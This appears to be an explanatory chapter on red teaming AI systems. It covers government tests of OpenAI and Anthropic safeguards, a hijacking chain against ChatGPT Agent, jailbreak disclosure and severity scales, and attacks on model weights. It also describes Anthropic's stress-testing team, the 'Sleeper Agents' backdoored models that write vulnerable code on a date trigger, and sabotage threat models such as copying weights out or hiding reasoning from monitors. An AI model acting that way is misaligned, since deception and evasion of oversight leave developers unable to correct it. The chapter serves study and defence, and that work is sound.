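Since one repair is rarely enough, developers often attack and repair a model several times. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models, released in 2024. The red team attacked the models, the developers retrained the models with added data aimed at the failures, and the red team attacked again. Repeating this cycle can make known kinds of failure rarer, but the last of the eight lessons in Microsoft's paper is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete".

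The UK's AI Security Institute began similar rounds with OpenAI in May 2025 to test safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, use versions of the main model without some of its safeguards, and switch off individual defences.

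The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product where harmful material could get in or out without triggering a check, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its classifiers further. It also used the universal jailbreaks the institute found as a test to measure and improve its monitoring.

OpenAI reports that by the end of the test, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The company concludes that it would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. That is plausible, but OpenAI had turned off account bans for the test, so the exercise didn't show whether a ban would have come in time.

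Its US counterpart, CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites for its user, in July 2025 and found two security flaws. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in.

CAISI first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the chain worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The quick fix was probably possible because the chain included ordinary software flaws, and breaking one link was enough to stop it. An attacker can still hijack an agent through the text the agent reads.

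Both institutes tested Anthropic's systems too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the work grew from early consultations into regular testing at various stages of model development. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits the tests with security improvements at both companies. CAISI is part of NIST, so this is the testers' view of their own work, but it matches what the companies report.

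### A bypass of Fable 5

The jailbreak that led to export controls on Fable 5 shows how disruptive a repair can be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls came on 12 June, three days after the model's release, and applied to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

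CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the technique. The outside report, the repair and the retest all happened within three weeks, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. But the new filter also blocks more harmless requests to write or debug code.

Anthropic didn't think the finding was serious. It says several less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. The government had evidently judged the finding more serious, and there was no agreed scale for comparing the two judgements.

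Since then, Anthropic has published an early draft of such a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and covers only jailbreaks related to hacking. Graders score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
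- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

If a jailbreak scores zero on the first point, the process ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer can't fix the problem soon, for instance.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

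This is a sensible way to avoid panic over jailbreaks that add nothing. It also means a dangerous ability will get a lower rating once several companies' models have it, even if attackers as a whole are then better off. A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model also has a reason to grade them low. By Anthropic's comparison, the Amazon finding would score at or near zero.

### Where findings get stuck

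Red-team findings can go unfixed for years, as they had at the US Defense Department. *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020), by the department's inspector general, checked whether the department had corrected problems from an audit in the 2013 fiscal year. It found that parts of the department hadn't consistently fixed the weaknesses red teams had identified, or listed the unfixed ones in a dated repair plan. The instruction that now requires a tracking official and a plan took effect in January 2024, nearly four years after the follow-up.

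In June 2026, the same office, under a newer name, reviewed 12 of its reports from the previous seven years, including the follow-up audit (DoW OIG, 2026). Across these reports, organisations repeatedly failed to scan their networks consistently, left known weaknesses open and installed updates late. One agency offered staff messaging and social media apps with known flaws, including a flaw that had been public since August 2020.

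The 12 reports made 41 recommendations, and the inspector general confirmed that the department had carried out 35. The department completed most of the individual repairs, but the same kinds of failure turned up elsewhere, much as similar jailbreaks turn up after one is patched. Most of these reports were about routine scanning and updates, so they don't show how many red-team findings are still open. They do suggest that an organisation receiving a red team's report often already struggles to fix the flaws it knows about.

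Delay is also riskier than it used to be. The inspector general warns that attackers can now target a newly known weakness within hours instead of weeks, and wants the department to reconsider its timelines, partly because AI has become so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

A finding can also be held up before it reaches everyone who could use it. In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a machine learning and security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was part of a NIST programme, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers chose testers from the 30 best performers in an earlier online exercise with 457 participants.

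Four organisations had volunteered their AI systems, which included Meta's Llama model and a tool that makes video avatars. The testers had to break the systems and judge whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teams. The Decoder reports that they found 139 new ways around the safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

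The testers wrote a report, but nobody published it. One of them confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hinted at the reason by noting that it was January 2025, when the US administration changed. The Decoder, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. There is strong evidence that the report stayed unpublished, but the claims about the motive are second-hand and mostly anonymous.

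Company representatives attended, so the makers of the four systems could start fixing the flaws. But anyone can download Llama and build a product on it, and those developers had no report from which to learn that they should test their products in Gujarati. People who used NIST's list didn't learn which categories had failed in practice. A version of the report without the working prompts could have helped both groups without helping attackers much. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues published a short account of how the event worked, but it doesn't list the flaws.

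### Reporting flaws from outside

People who find a flaw on their own need somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025). They found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. A company that accepts reports about leaking databases may therefore have no process for reports about jailbreaks.

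*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the disclosure options at the leading developers as of August 2026.

| Where to report | Who can use it | What the finder may tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | May tell other affected companies, and the public once the timing is agreed |
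| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | People whom the company accepts and who sign a confidentiality agreement | Nothing without the company's consent |
| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | No special terms, but also no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | No special terms, but also no promise of action |

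Barton-Cooper says he wrote to SpaceXAI's address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave both work with people who find jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so neither is neutral. But outsiders can check most of their account against the companies' published terms.

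Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right, because a quick filter can block attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Even a temporary block is worth having when a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, and the company must know about the attack before it can block it.

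Confidentiality agreements are meant to stop criminals from using a jailbreak before the company blocks it. However, Anthropic's weapons bounty also forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that the agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers.

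The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. Everyone who can block the attack needs to know first, including each affected developer and any company that runs its own copy of an affected model. Governments need to know early if the jailbreak helps with weapons or attacks on critical systems. Users and the public can learn the details later, when publication no longer helps attackers more than defenders.

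Getting findings to the defenders depends largely on goodwill. Someone who reports a jailbreak through a weapons-related bounty program may not be free to warn a second company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have an agreement to share such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for figures on how much the members use it.

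People who find computer security flaws can report them to CERT/CC, a coordination centre set up at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. It helps the affected companies arrange repairs, then publishes an advisory. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret in the meantime, but only for a limited period, so no single company can keep it hidden indefinitely. FLARE-AI, a free tool that university researchers released in July 2026, sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. It is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to take part.

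A coordinator can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a safer version, but the old copies will keep the flaw. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect some disclosures to take longer and involve more parties. Each extra party makes an early leak more likely, so a coordinator may have to choose between warning everyone who runs a copy and keeping the jailbreak secret until the largest services have blocked it.

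### What a working feedback loop needs

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is only for show unless the organisation tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems. The organisation doesn't have to fix every weakness, but it has to decide what to do about each one.

That decision needs an owner with the authority to carry it out. In the case of the fake warning, a junior engineer could write the filter, but only someone more senior could switch off the payment feature until the filter is ready. The owner also has to deal with the model's developer, so that someone is responsible for the part of the repair that the bank can't do.

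The repair should have a deadline based on how serious the danger is, and a temporary measure if the work will take longer than that. An accepted risk should also have a date for review. The bank might reasonably accept the fake warning while a hundred customers are trying out the assistant, but it would have to decide again before releasing it to a million.

Someone who didn't make the repair should retest it. They should repeat the original attack many times, because a model's answers vary, and then try to get the same result with different wording or through a different source of text. The bank should rerun these tests whenever the developer updates the model, since an update can bring an old weakness back.

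Finally, the bank has to check what else the repair has changed. The testers could send the assistant a few hundred genuine payment messages, including some that sound like orders, such as "call me about the rent". If the filter hides too many genuine messages, customers will complain, and someone at the bank will eventually turn it off.

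## Red teaming an AI organisation and its plans

A red team can test the company that makes a model rather than the model itself. It may try to break in and steal something, as a security red team would at a bank. Or it may look for flaws in the company's reasoning for building or releasing the model, without attacking any computer systems.

### Breaking into an AI company

The most valuable thing to steal is usually the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would avoid that cost and need little more than computers to run the model. The developer's filters, monitoring and account bans would no longer apply. The model might still refuse some requests, but the thief could retrain it not to.

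RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and estimated which classes could carry out each kind of attack. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. RAND also describes five levels of security, so that a company can say which attackers it expects to keep out.

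These estimates are rough averages of expert opinion, and a company can't tell from them whether its own defences work. In a newsletter about the study, RAND advises AI companies to have third parties run red-team exercises that imitate the relevant attackers. It also advises them to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up programmes that watch for dishonest insiders.

Such an exercise could follow the same phases as CISA's, with a different objective. The red team might have to copy a dummy file as large as the weights out of the network, so that the real weights stay inside. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which RAND thinks makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Noticing it still requires someone to monitor the traffic. In CISA's 2023 exercise, 8 gigabytes of stray traffic raised no alarm, and a thief could send the weights out slowly in small pieces.

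A different brief might cover training data, where the bigger danger may be that an intruder alters it. The red team could add a harmless marked document to a dataset and see whether anyone removes it before training starts. Staff accounts are also worth testing because a single account may give access to both the data and the weights.

Research know-how is harder to protect than either. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework to the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train. It lists 44 ways to obtain these techniques, including casual conversations, conference talks and screens visible to visitors. Experts consulted for the paper rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

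A red teamer could pose as a fellow researcher at a conference and see what information people give away. But red teams usually can't use bribes or threats, so part of this route would go untested, even though the experts consider it among the easiest.

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. A red team could test this by starting with one ordinary employee's account and seeing how much of a secret technique it could piece together. At the highest levels of protection, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, which would slow their work.

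AI companies publish far less about tests of their own networks than about jailbreaks. Google's red team has tried to copy models, and METR's employee attacked the systems that monitor Anthropic's agents, but neither exercise tested every route to the model weights. The companies have good reason for secrecy, because an account of a near miss would help future attackers. CISA avoided this problem by not naming the organisation it tested. Anonymity would be harder to preserve with so few leading AI developers, but a company could at least publish what kind of attacker its red team imitated, whether the team reached the weights, and how long the defenders took to notice.

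### Attacking a plan

The best-known school for red-teaming plans was the US Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. It taught officers and government officials to challenge assumptions and consider other points of view. Majumdar and colleagues credit it with turning an ad hoc practice into a systematic method, and link its creation to the intelligence failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq.

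Three techniques from this kind of red teaming would work on the imaginary bank's plan for an AI assistant.

In a premortem, everyone assumes that the plan has already failed and writes down why before any discussion. The bank's staff might imagine that the assistant launched a year ago and the bank has just withdrawn it. A lawyer might blame wrong advice about loans, and a fraud analyst might blame fake security warnings. They can raise these problems without opposing the project, which makes it easier to speak up in front of a boss who supports it.

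In an assumptions check, the group lists everything that must be true for the plan to work, then asks how anyone knows each item is true and what would happen if it weren't. The bank's plan assumes that customers read a payment before they approve it. If most of them tap "approve" without reading, the approval step protects hardly anyone. The bank could find out by recording how long customers spend on the approval screen.

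The bank could also appoint a devil's advocate, who might argue for cancelling the assistant and hiring more people to answer the phones.

### Questions at seven stages

Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly red-team what they have already built. They propose that a red team should question a project at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's shutdown. Here is one question for each stage, adapted to the bank's assistant.

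| Stage | A question the red team might ask |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does the bank need an AI assistant at all? |
| Design | What will the assistant tell a customer when it isn't sure? |
| Data | Which customers hardly appear in the data? |
| Development | Could someone tamper with the outside software it uses? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, can customers still make payments? |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice if the answers slowly got worse? |
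| Retirement | What will happen to the stored conversations? |

At inception, before the bank has written any code, the red team would first ask whether AI is the right solution. Suppose the bank's records show that most calls are about three topics. A clearer help page on those topics might cost less than an AI system, and it would avoid the risk of the system giving customers a made-up loan charge.

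The team would then ask who wants the project and whom it would affect. If the sponsor hopes to close the call centre, customers who can't use the app could lose their only way to get help, even if the assistant works as designed. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to play through scenarios like this, in which the technology succeeds but the project fails commercially, ethically or socially.

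Next, the team would ask how an adversary might exploit the finished product. Someone might point out that strangers can write the messages attached to payments. At this stage, the bank can add a line to the plan saying that the assistant will never read those messages, whereas making that decision after launch would mean taking a feature away from customers.

Finally, the bank has to agree on how the assistant should behave and what it must never do. One rule might be never to prepare a payment because of text written by someone other than the customer. Writing such a rule can expose disagreements. The product manager may want the assistant to pay a bill from an emailed invoice, which the rule would forbid.

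The proposal would catch problems that testing a finished chatbot couldn't fix, but Majumdar and colleagues don't report trying it on a real project. The list is also so broad that a good project manager would ask many of the same questions. Red teaming adds something only if the people asking them are independent and can tell someone senior that the project should stop.

### Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team

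Anthropic has a standing team that looks for flaws in the company's case that its models are safe. Evan Hubinger set up this alignment stress-testing team in early 2024. If Anthropic's plans for keeping AI under control won't work, the team's job is to show that they won't and that the company needs to change course. The team is separate from the Frontier Red Team, which studies what the models can do.

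In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) calls his team a "second line of defense". Other staff test the models, build the safeguards and write reports on both. His team looks for flaws in those reports before the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy decide what to do with a model.

The team also studies misbehaviour by deliberately building models that misbehave, much as medical researchers give mice a disease to study it. In its first big project, "Sleeper Agents", the researchers built models that put security flaws into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Because the researchers had trained the behaviour in on purpose, the project couldn't show how likely a model is to develop it by accident, only that the usual training might not fix it if one did.

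The team's best-documented review was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe. The report judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It was practice for a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's policy would require a safety case for more capable models.

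*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes an initial plan to make three separate arguments: that the model couldn't carry out serious sabotage, that it didn't want to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. According to the paper, none of these was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do "quite scary things". Rare lapses in a model's behaviour couldn't be ruled out, and the company's monitoring had gaps.

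They therefore worked through nine ways sabotage might lead to disaster, such as tampering with safety research or copying the model's weights to an outside computer. This took about six months and conversations with hundreds of people. It revealed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although two or three of the nine arguments depended on it. A security red team might have found the same problem by breaking in.

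The stress-testing team and METR both reviewed the report. Anthropic gave them the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether it was right to remove them (Anthropic, 2025). Both reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman says the stress-testing team checked the facts, analysed many of the results itself, and disagreed with some of the framing.

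Questions from the outsiders at METR also exposed a misunderstanding among Anthropic's staff about the models' training, which the company had missed. One way to catch a model planning sabotage is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information there. This is only one case, but it suggests that an internal team with full access may still share its colleagues' mistaken beliefs.

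The exercise also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4. The model came out in May 2025, and the report and reviews appeared that October. Anthropic's policy didn't yet require them, and Bowman wants future reports to be produced much faster.

Later reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of another Anthropic report on the dangers of AI automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

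The stress-testing team may have raised METR's points inside the company, so METR's criticism doesn't show that the team did a poor job. Anthropic still has the team review its reports, and METR saw a draft of the team's review of the Opus 4.6 report. A more serious objection is that the team may question details but not the company's basic strategy. "Sleeper Agents" warned of a danger that Anthropic already took seriously, so a finding that the company should stop selling a profitable model would be a tougher test.

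Outside review isn't guaranteed. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but hadn't.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Red team members disagree because it's their job. Psychologists have studied whether assigned disagreement helps a group think, and their results seem to conflict.

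In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis of devil's advocacy and a related technique, dialectical inquiry. In a typical experiment, some people receive only an expert's recommendation, while others also receive a critique of it (devil's advocacy) or a rival plan based on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that earlier research found both techniques better than relying on an expert whose advice goes unchallenged.

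Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist, asked whether an appointed critic works as well as a sincere one. She describes one of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant decided how much compensation to award in a legal case, and learned that two other people agreed with the participant on a low sum. In one version, a fourth person agreed too. In the others, the fourth person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

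The experimenters wrote the other people's arguments in advance and gave the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter identical ones. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, whereas sincere dissent led people to think more widely.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it mattered if people knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Some participants knew that the advocate believed the assigned argument, some knew that the advocate didn't, and others weren't told. This time, the study measured the number and quality of the solutions participants came up with. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one known to believe the assigned argument.

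In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. That may well be true in a meeting, but it can't fully explain the compensation experiment, where the other side's arguments were fixed in advance. Participants may have taken the argument less seriously once they knew somebody had ordered it.

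An appointed critic can be better than none and worse than a sincere one, so Varol (2018) goes too far in concluding from research of this kind that appointing a devil's advocate "doesn't work". Schwenk's meta-analysis compared devil's advocacy with no challenge at all, while the main comparison in Nemeth's experiments was with a sincere opponent. Schwenk also looked at whether judgements improved, whereas Nemeth measured the range of people's thoughts and solutions, and a group can think of many solutions and still choose a bad one.

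An assigned red team is therefore worth having at an AI company if nobody would otherwise challenge its plans, but it shouldn't replace people who really disagree. De Dreu and Weingart cite a study in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion began. A red team can help by passing other people's doubts on to the company's leaders. Hubinger, for instance, has invited people with concerns about Anthropic's safety practices to bring them to him.

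The experiments also give a red team reason to rely on evidence more than argument. Nemeth's dissenters could only argue, so it mattered whether they believed what they said. If a red team shows that any employee can open a folder containing the weights, the finding holds whether or not the team was paid to look. The CIA managers who opposed a standing devil's advocate in 1974 were worried about analysts' opinions, which were harder to check.

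A red team should also be free to agree with the plan. If it has to object to everything, decision-makers can't use its objections to tell which plans are bad. Anthropic's team could endorse the sabotage report's conclusion while criticising parts of the argument, which made both its agreement and its criticism more informative. "Find out whether this argument holds" might therefore be a better instruction than "argue that this model is dangerous". None of these experiments tested such an instruction, or a team with months to investigate.

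One group of outside reviewers examined a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers listed other plausible readings of the evidence and developed the three most promising into full counter-arguments. They didn't have to pretend to believe these counter-arguments, and Google could answer each one with further tests.

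## Whether AI and security red teaming should be one practice

A bank that adds an AI assistant to its app could hire one red team to attack the whole service, or one team for its network and another for the model. Researchers disagree about which is better. Some want AI red teaming to become a branch of security red teaming, while others want AI to have its own institutions. Others care less about who runs the tests than about who decides what counts as harm. Some critics think the term "red teaming" is too vague to use in a regulation.

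### The case for a merger

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University or its Software Engineering Institute, base their argument on how attackers behave. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more AI models inside many layers of ordinary software. A thief who wants customer records will use whichever way in is easier, the model or a badly configured server, so a red team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, isn't imitating that thief.

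Such a team may also miss attacks that combine a weakness in the model with one in the systems around it. Suppose a message attached to a payment can make the bank's assistant use any of its tools, and one of those tools can change a customer's phone number without further checks. Together, these weaknesses would let a fraudster take over an account. But the people testing the model might not know what the tool can do, and the people testing the network might think the tool is safe because only the assistant can reach it. Sinha and colleagues point out that parts that are safe individually can be unsafe together. A system can also be secure despite having an insecure part, if the controls around that part are good enough.

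A merger would also save work. Security red teams already have rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and large shared toolkits such as Metasploit, while tools for attacking AI are often unmaintained research code. Sinha and colleagues think extending what exists would be quicker and cheaper than building it again. They note that security testers have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and internet-connected devices.

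Their main evidence that the two fields work separately is a 2025 review by some of the same people, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*. It recorded which stages of an exercise each field's literature reports.

| Stage | 69 security papers | 99 AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing goals and rules beforehand | Some | None |
| Scanning the target | Some | None |
| Analysing its vulnerabilities | Some | None |
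| Exploiting conventional software | Some | None |
| Exploiting an AI component | None | All |

*What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, security vendor Adversa AI's summary of the review, adds that 93 of the 99 AI papers tested only direct prompts and that eight reported responsible disclosure. It also says that 85% of AI red teaming is devoted to jailbreaks, which is hard to reconcile with 93 out of 99, so these figures are less reliable than those in the table.

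The choice of papers probably explains some of this contrast. A paper about a new jailbreak describes a method, so it wouldn't normally report an agreement with a client, and a search for papers on AI red teaming will also return papers about attacks on AI. The review is good evidence that the two groups of researchers rarely study the same systems, but weaker evidence that working red teams skip the missing stages.

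### Testing the whole system in a wargame

The review also criticised AI red teams for concentrating on the model instead of the system and for having little connection to real-world harm, according to *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026). The paper quotes the review's complaint that researchers make attacks more efficient, "often without thorough consideration of real-world impact".

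Walsh and colleagues, who also work at Carnegie Mellon, tried a broader approach in a wargame. The blue team had to protect a drone swarm that guarded a military base. One person supervised the swarm with the help of AI models. The red team planned its attacks without full knowledge of the design.

Both sides used versions of STPA-Sec, a method that applies safety engineering to security. They first listed the losses that mattered, such as deaths or a failed mission. They then worked back to the dangerous situations that could cause those losses, and to the commands that could create those situations, before looking for attacks.

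The red team came up with 21 attacks. The blue team hadn't anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Some attacks targeted an AI model, for example by using printed patterns to hide people from the image recognition software, but others did not, such as jamming radio signals or draining a drone's battery.

One of the simplest attacks worked because the blue team had no defence against it. The drones automatically investigated anything ambiguous, so the attackers created something ambiguous to draw a drone away from the real threat. Another attack, in which soldiers disguised themselves as friendly forces, failed because the base's own troops carried identification tags that the drones could read.

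These outcomes came from a game, and Walsh and colleagues say that only a practical test could show whether the printed patterns would work. They also didn't give the same drones to a team that attacked only the models, so the exercise can't show how many more attacks the broader method finds. It does show the kind of failure a merged team is most likely to catch, where a model behaves as intended but the system around it makes that behaviour a weakness.

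### The case for separate institutions

Opponents of merging the two practices think AI differs too much from other software. Sinha and colleagues report that these opponents want new coordination centres for AI flaws and separate bug bounties with different rules. Some also fear that security's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

Some security professionals share parts of this view. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, the panellist Gavin Klondike calls AI red teaming more holistic than the traditional kind because it covers "safety, ethics, and system behavior, not just security". The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* argues that traditional red teaming is inadequate for AI, which needs a wider range of techniques and skills.

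The bank's assistant shows why the difference matters. Suppose it wrongly tells one customer in 200 that a missed loan payment costs nothing. Nobody has broken in, and there is no faulty line of code to find. A tester who asks the question 50 times has a 78% chance of never seeing the wrong answer.

A disclosure centre that expects a reproducible flaw might turn away a customer who reported a failure that was hard to reproduce. A centre designed for AI could record the wording and the model's version, then look for similar reports from other customers. It could find a rare failure that a red team with a few weeks and a single objective would probably miss.

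Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI and software differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because an adversary will take the easiest path through either. This is a good argument about attacks, but it doesn't help with the loan advice, which involves no adversary.

But separate centres could also miss dangers that arise from a combination of flaws. The two software flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were dangerous only in combination with an attack that hijacked the agent. If different people had reported the software flaws to one centre and the hijacking to another, both centres might have missed the danger.

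Existing arrangements mix the two approaches. FLARE-AI uses security's disclosure process, and Anthropic's draft severity scale covers only jailbreaks related to hacking. A shared place to report flaws, with forms and severity scales that suit AI, would keep most of the benefits of both. Companies would still have to act on the reports, whoever collects them. Sinha and colleagues recall that OpenAI blocked the attack that made ChatGPT print its training data, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

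### Who decides what counts as harm

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures that showed Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google caused the failure itself, with no intruder involved, by adding hidden diversity terms to users' requests. Google meant the terms to correct a bias, so that a request for pictures of chief executives, for example, wouldn't produce only white men.

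Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, use this case to show how hard it is to say what a model should do. Some people objected to the historical error, while others objected to correcting for bias at all. A tester could have measured how often the pictures appeared, but Google would still have had to decide which pictures were acceptable.

The report comes from Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit. The researchers conducted 26 interviews and took part in three public red-teaming events, including the 2023 competition at DEF CON. They ask whose interests red teaming protects, and whether the public is something to secure or a resource for companies to use. They want people outside the companies to help decide what counts as a failure, starting while developers are still building the system.

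At most public events, people can only test a finished product. *Experimental Publics* distinguishes between instrumental and deliberative feedback from the public. For instrumental feedback, the bank might pay customers to send the assistant awkward questions. For deliberative feedback, it might ask people in debt whether they want an assistant to discuss missed payments with them at all. They might say that the assistant should pass such calls to a person, even when it can answer correctly. Neither a security team nor an AI disclosure centre would be likely to report a correct answer as a failure.

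As a precedent for giving outsiders this kind of influence, Singh and colleagues mention the AIDS activists without scientific training who helped shape US government research on the disease. They also acknowledge that "the public" has no single view, and treat disagreement as a normal part of democracy. But a developer still has to choose how the model will behave, and Singh and colleagues are better at explaining why more people should take part in that choice than how to settle it.

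The report's evidence has limits too. The nonprofit behind it helped host the DEF CON event, and the interviews don't measure whether public involvement finds more harms than expert testing. Kennedy and colleagues, who favour large public exercises, say few people have tried to put the idea into practice.

Academic research on jailbreaks somewhat supports the complaint that red teaming leaves people out. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues concluded that people who make red-teaming datasets tend to overlook the context of a conversation, the type of interaction and who the user is. All three matter in the loan example, because a vague answer that only annoys one customer could make another miss a payment.

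Singh and colleagues agree with supporters of a merger that red teaming an AI system takes more than typing prompts. They argue that established red teams examine people and routines as well as technology, and they compare this approach with research on how normal working practices contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### "Security theater"

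In their 2024 study *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk would "verge on security theater", a term for measures that look reassuring but do little to make anyone safer. They were criticising public definitions of red teaming, and accepted that companies might be doing effective work in private.

The study examined six exercises: two run by Anthropic, one each by Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, and the DEF CON competition. Two lasted six or seven months, while crowd testers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some of these testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

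All six exercises found problems, but none led developers to withhold a model, and only three led to specific examples being published. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems. Even so, in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, so the study doesn't justify abandoning it.

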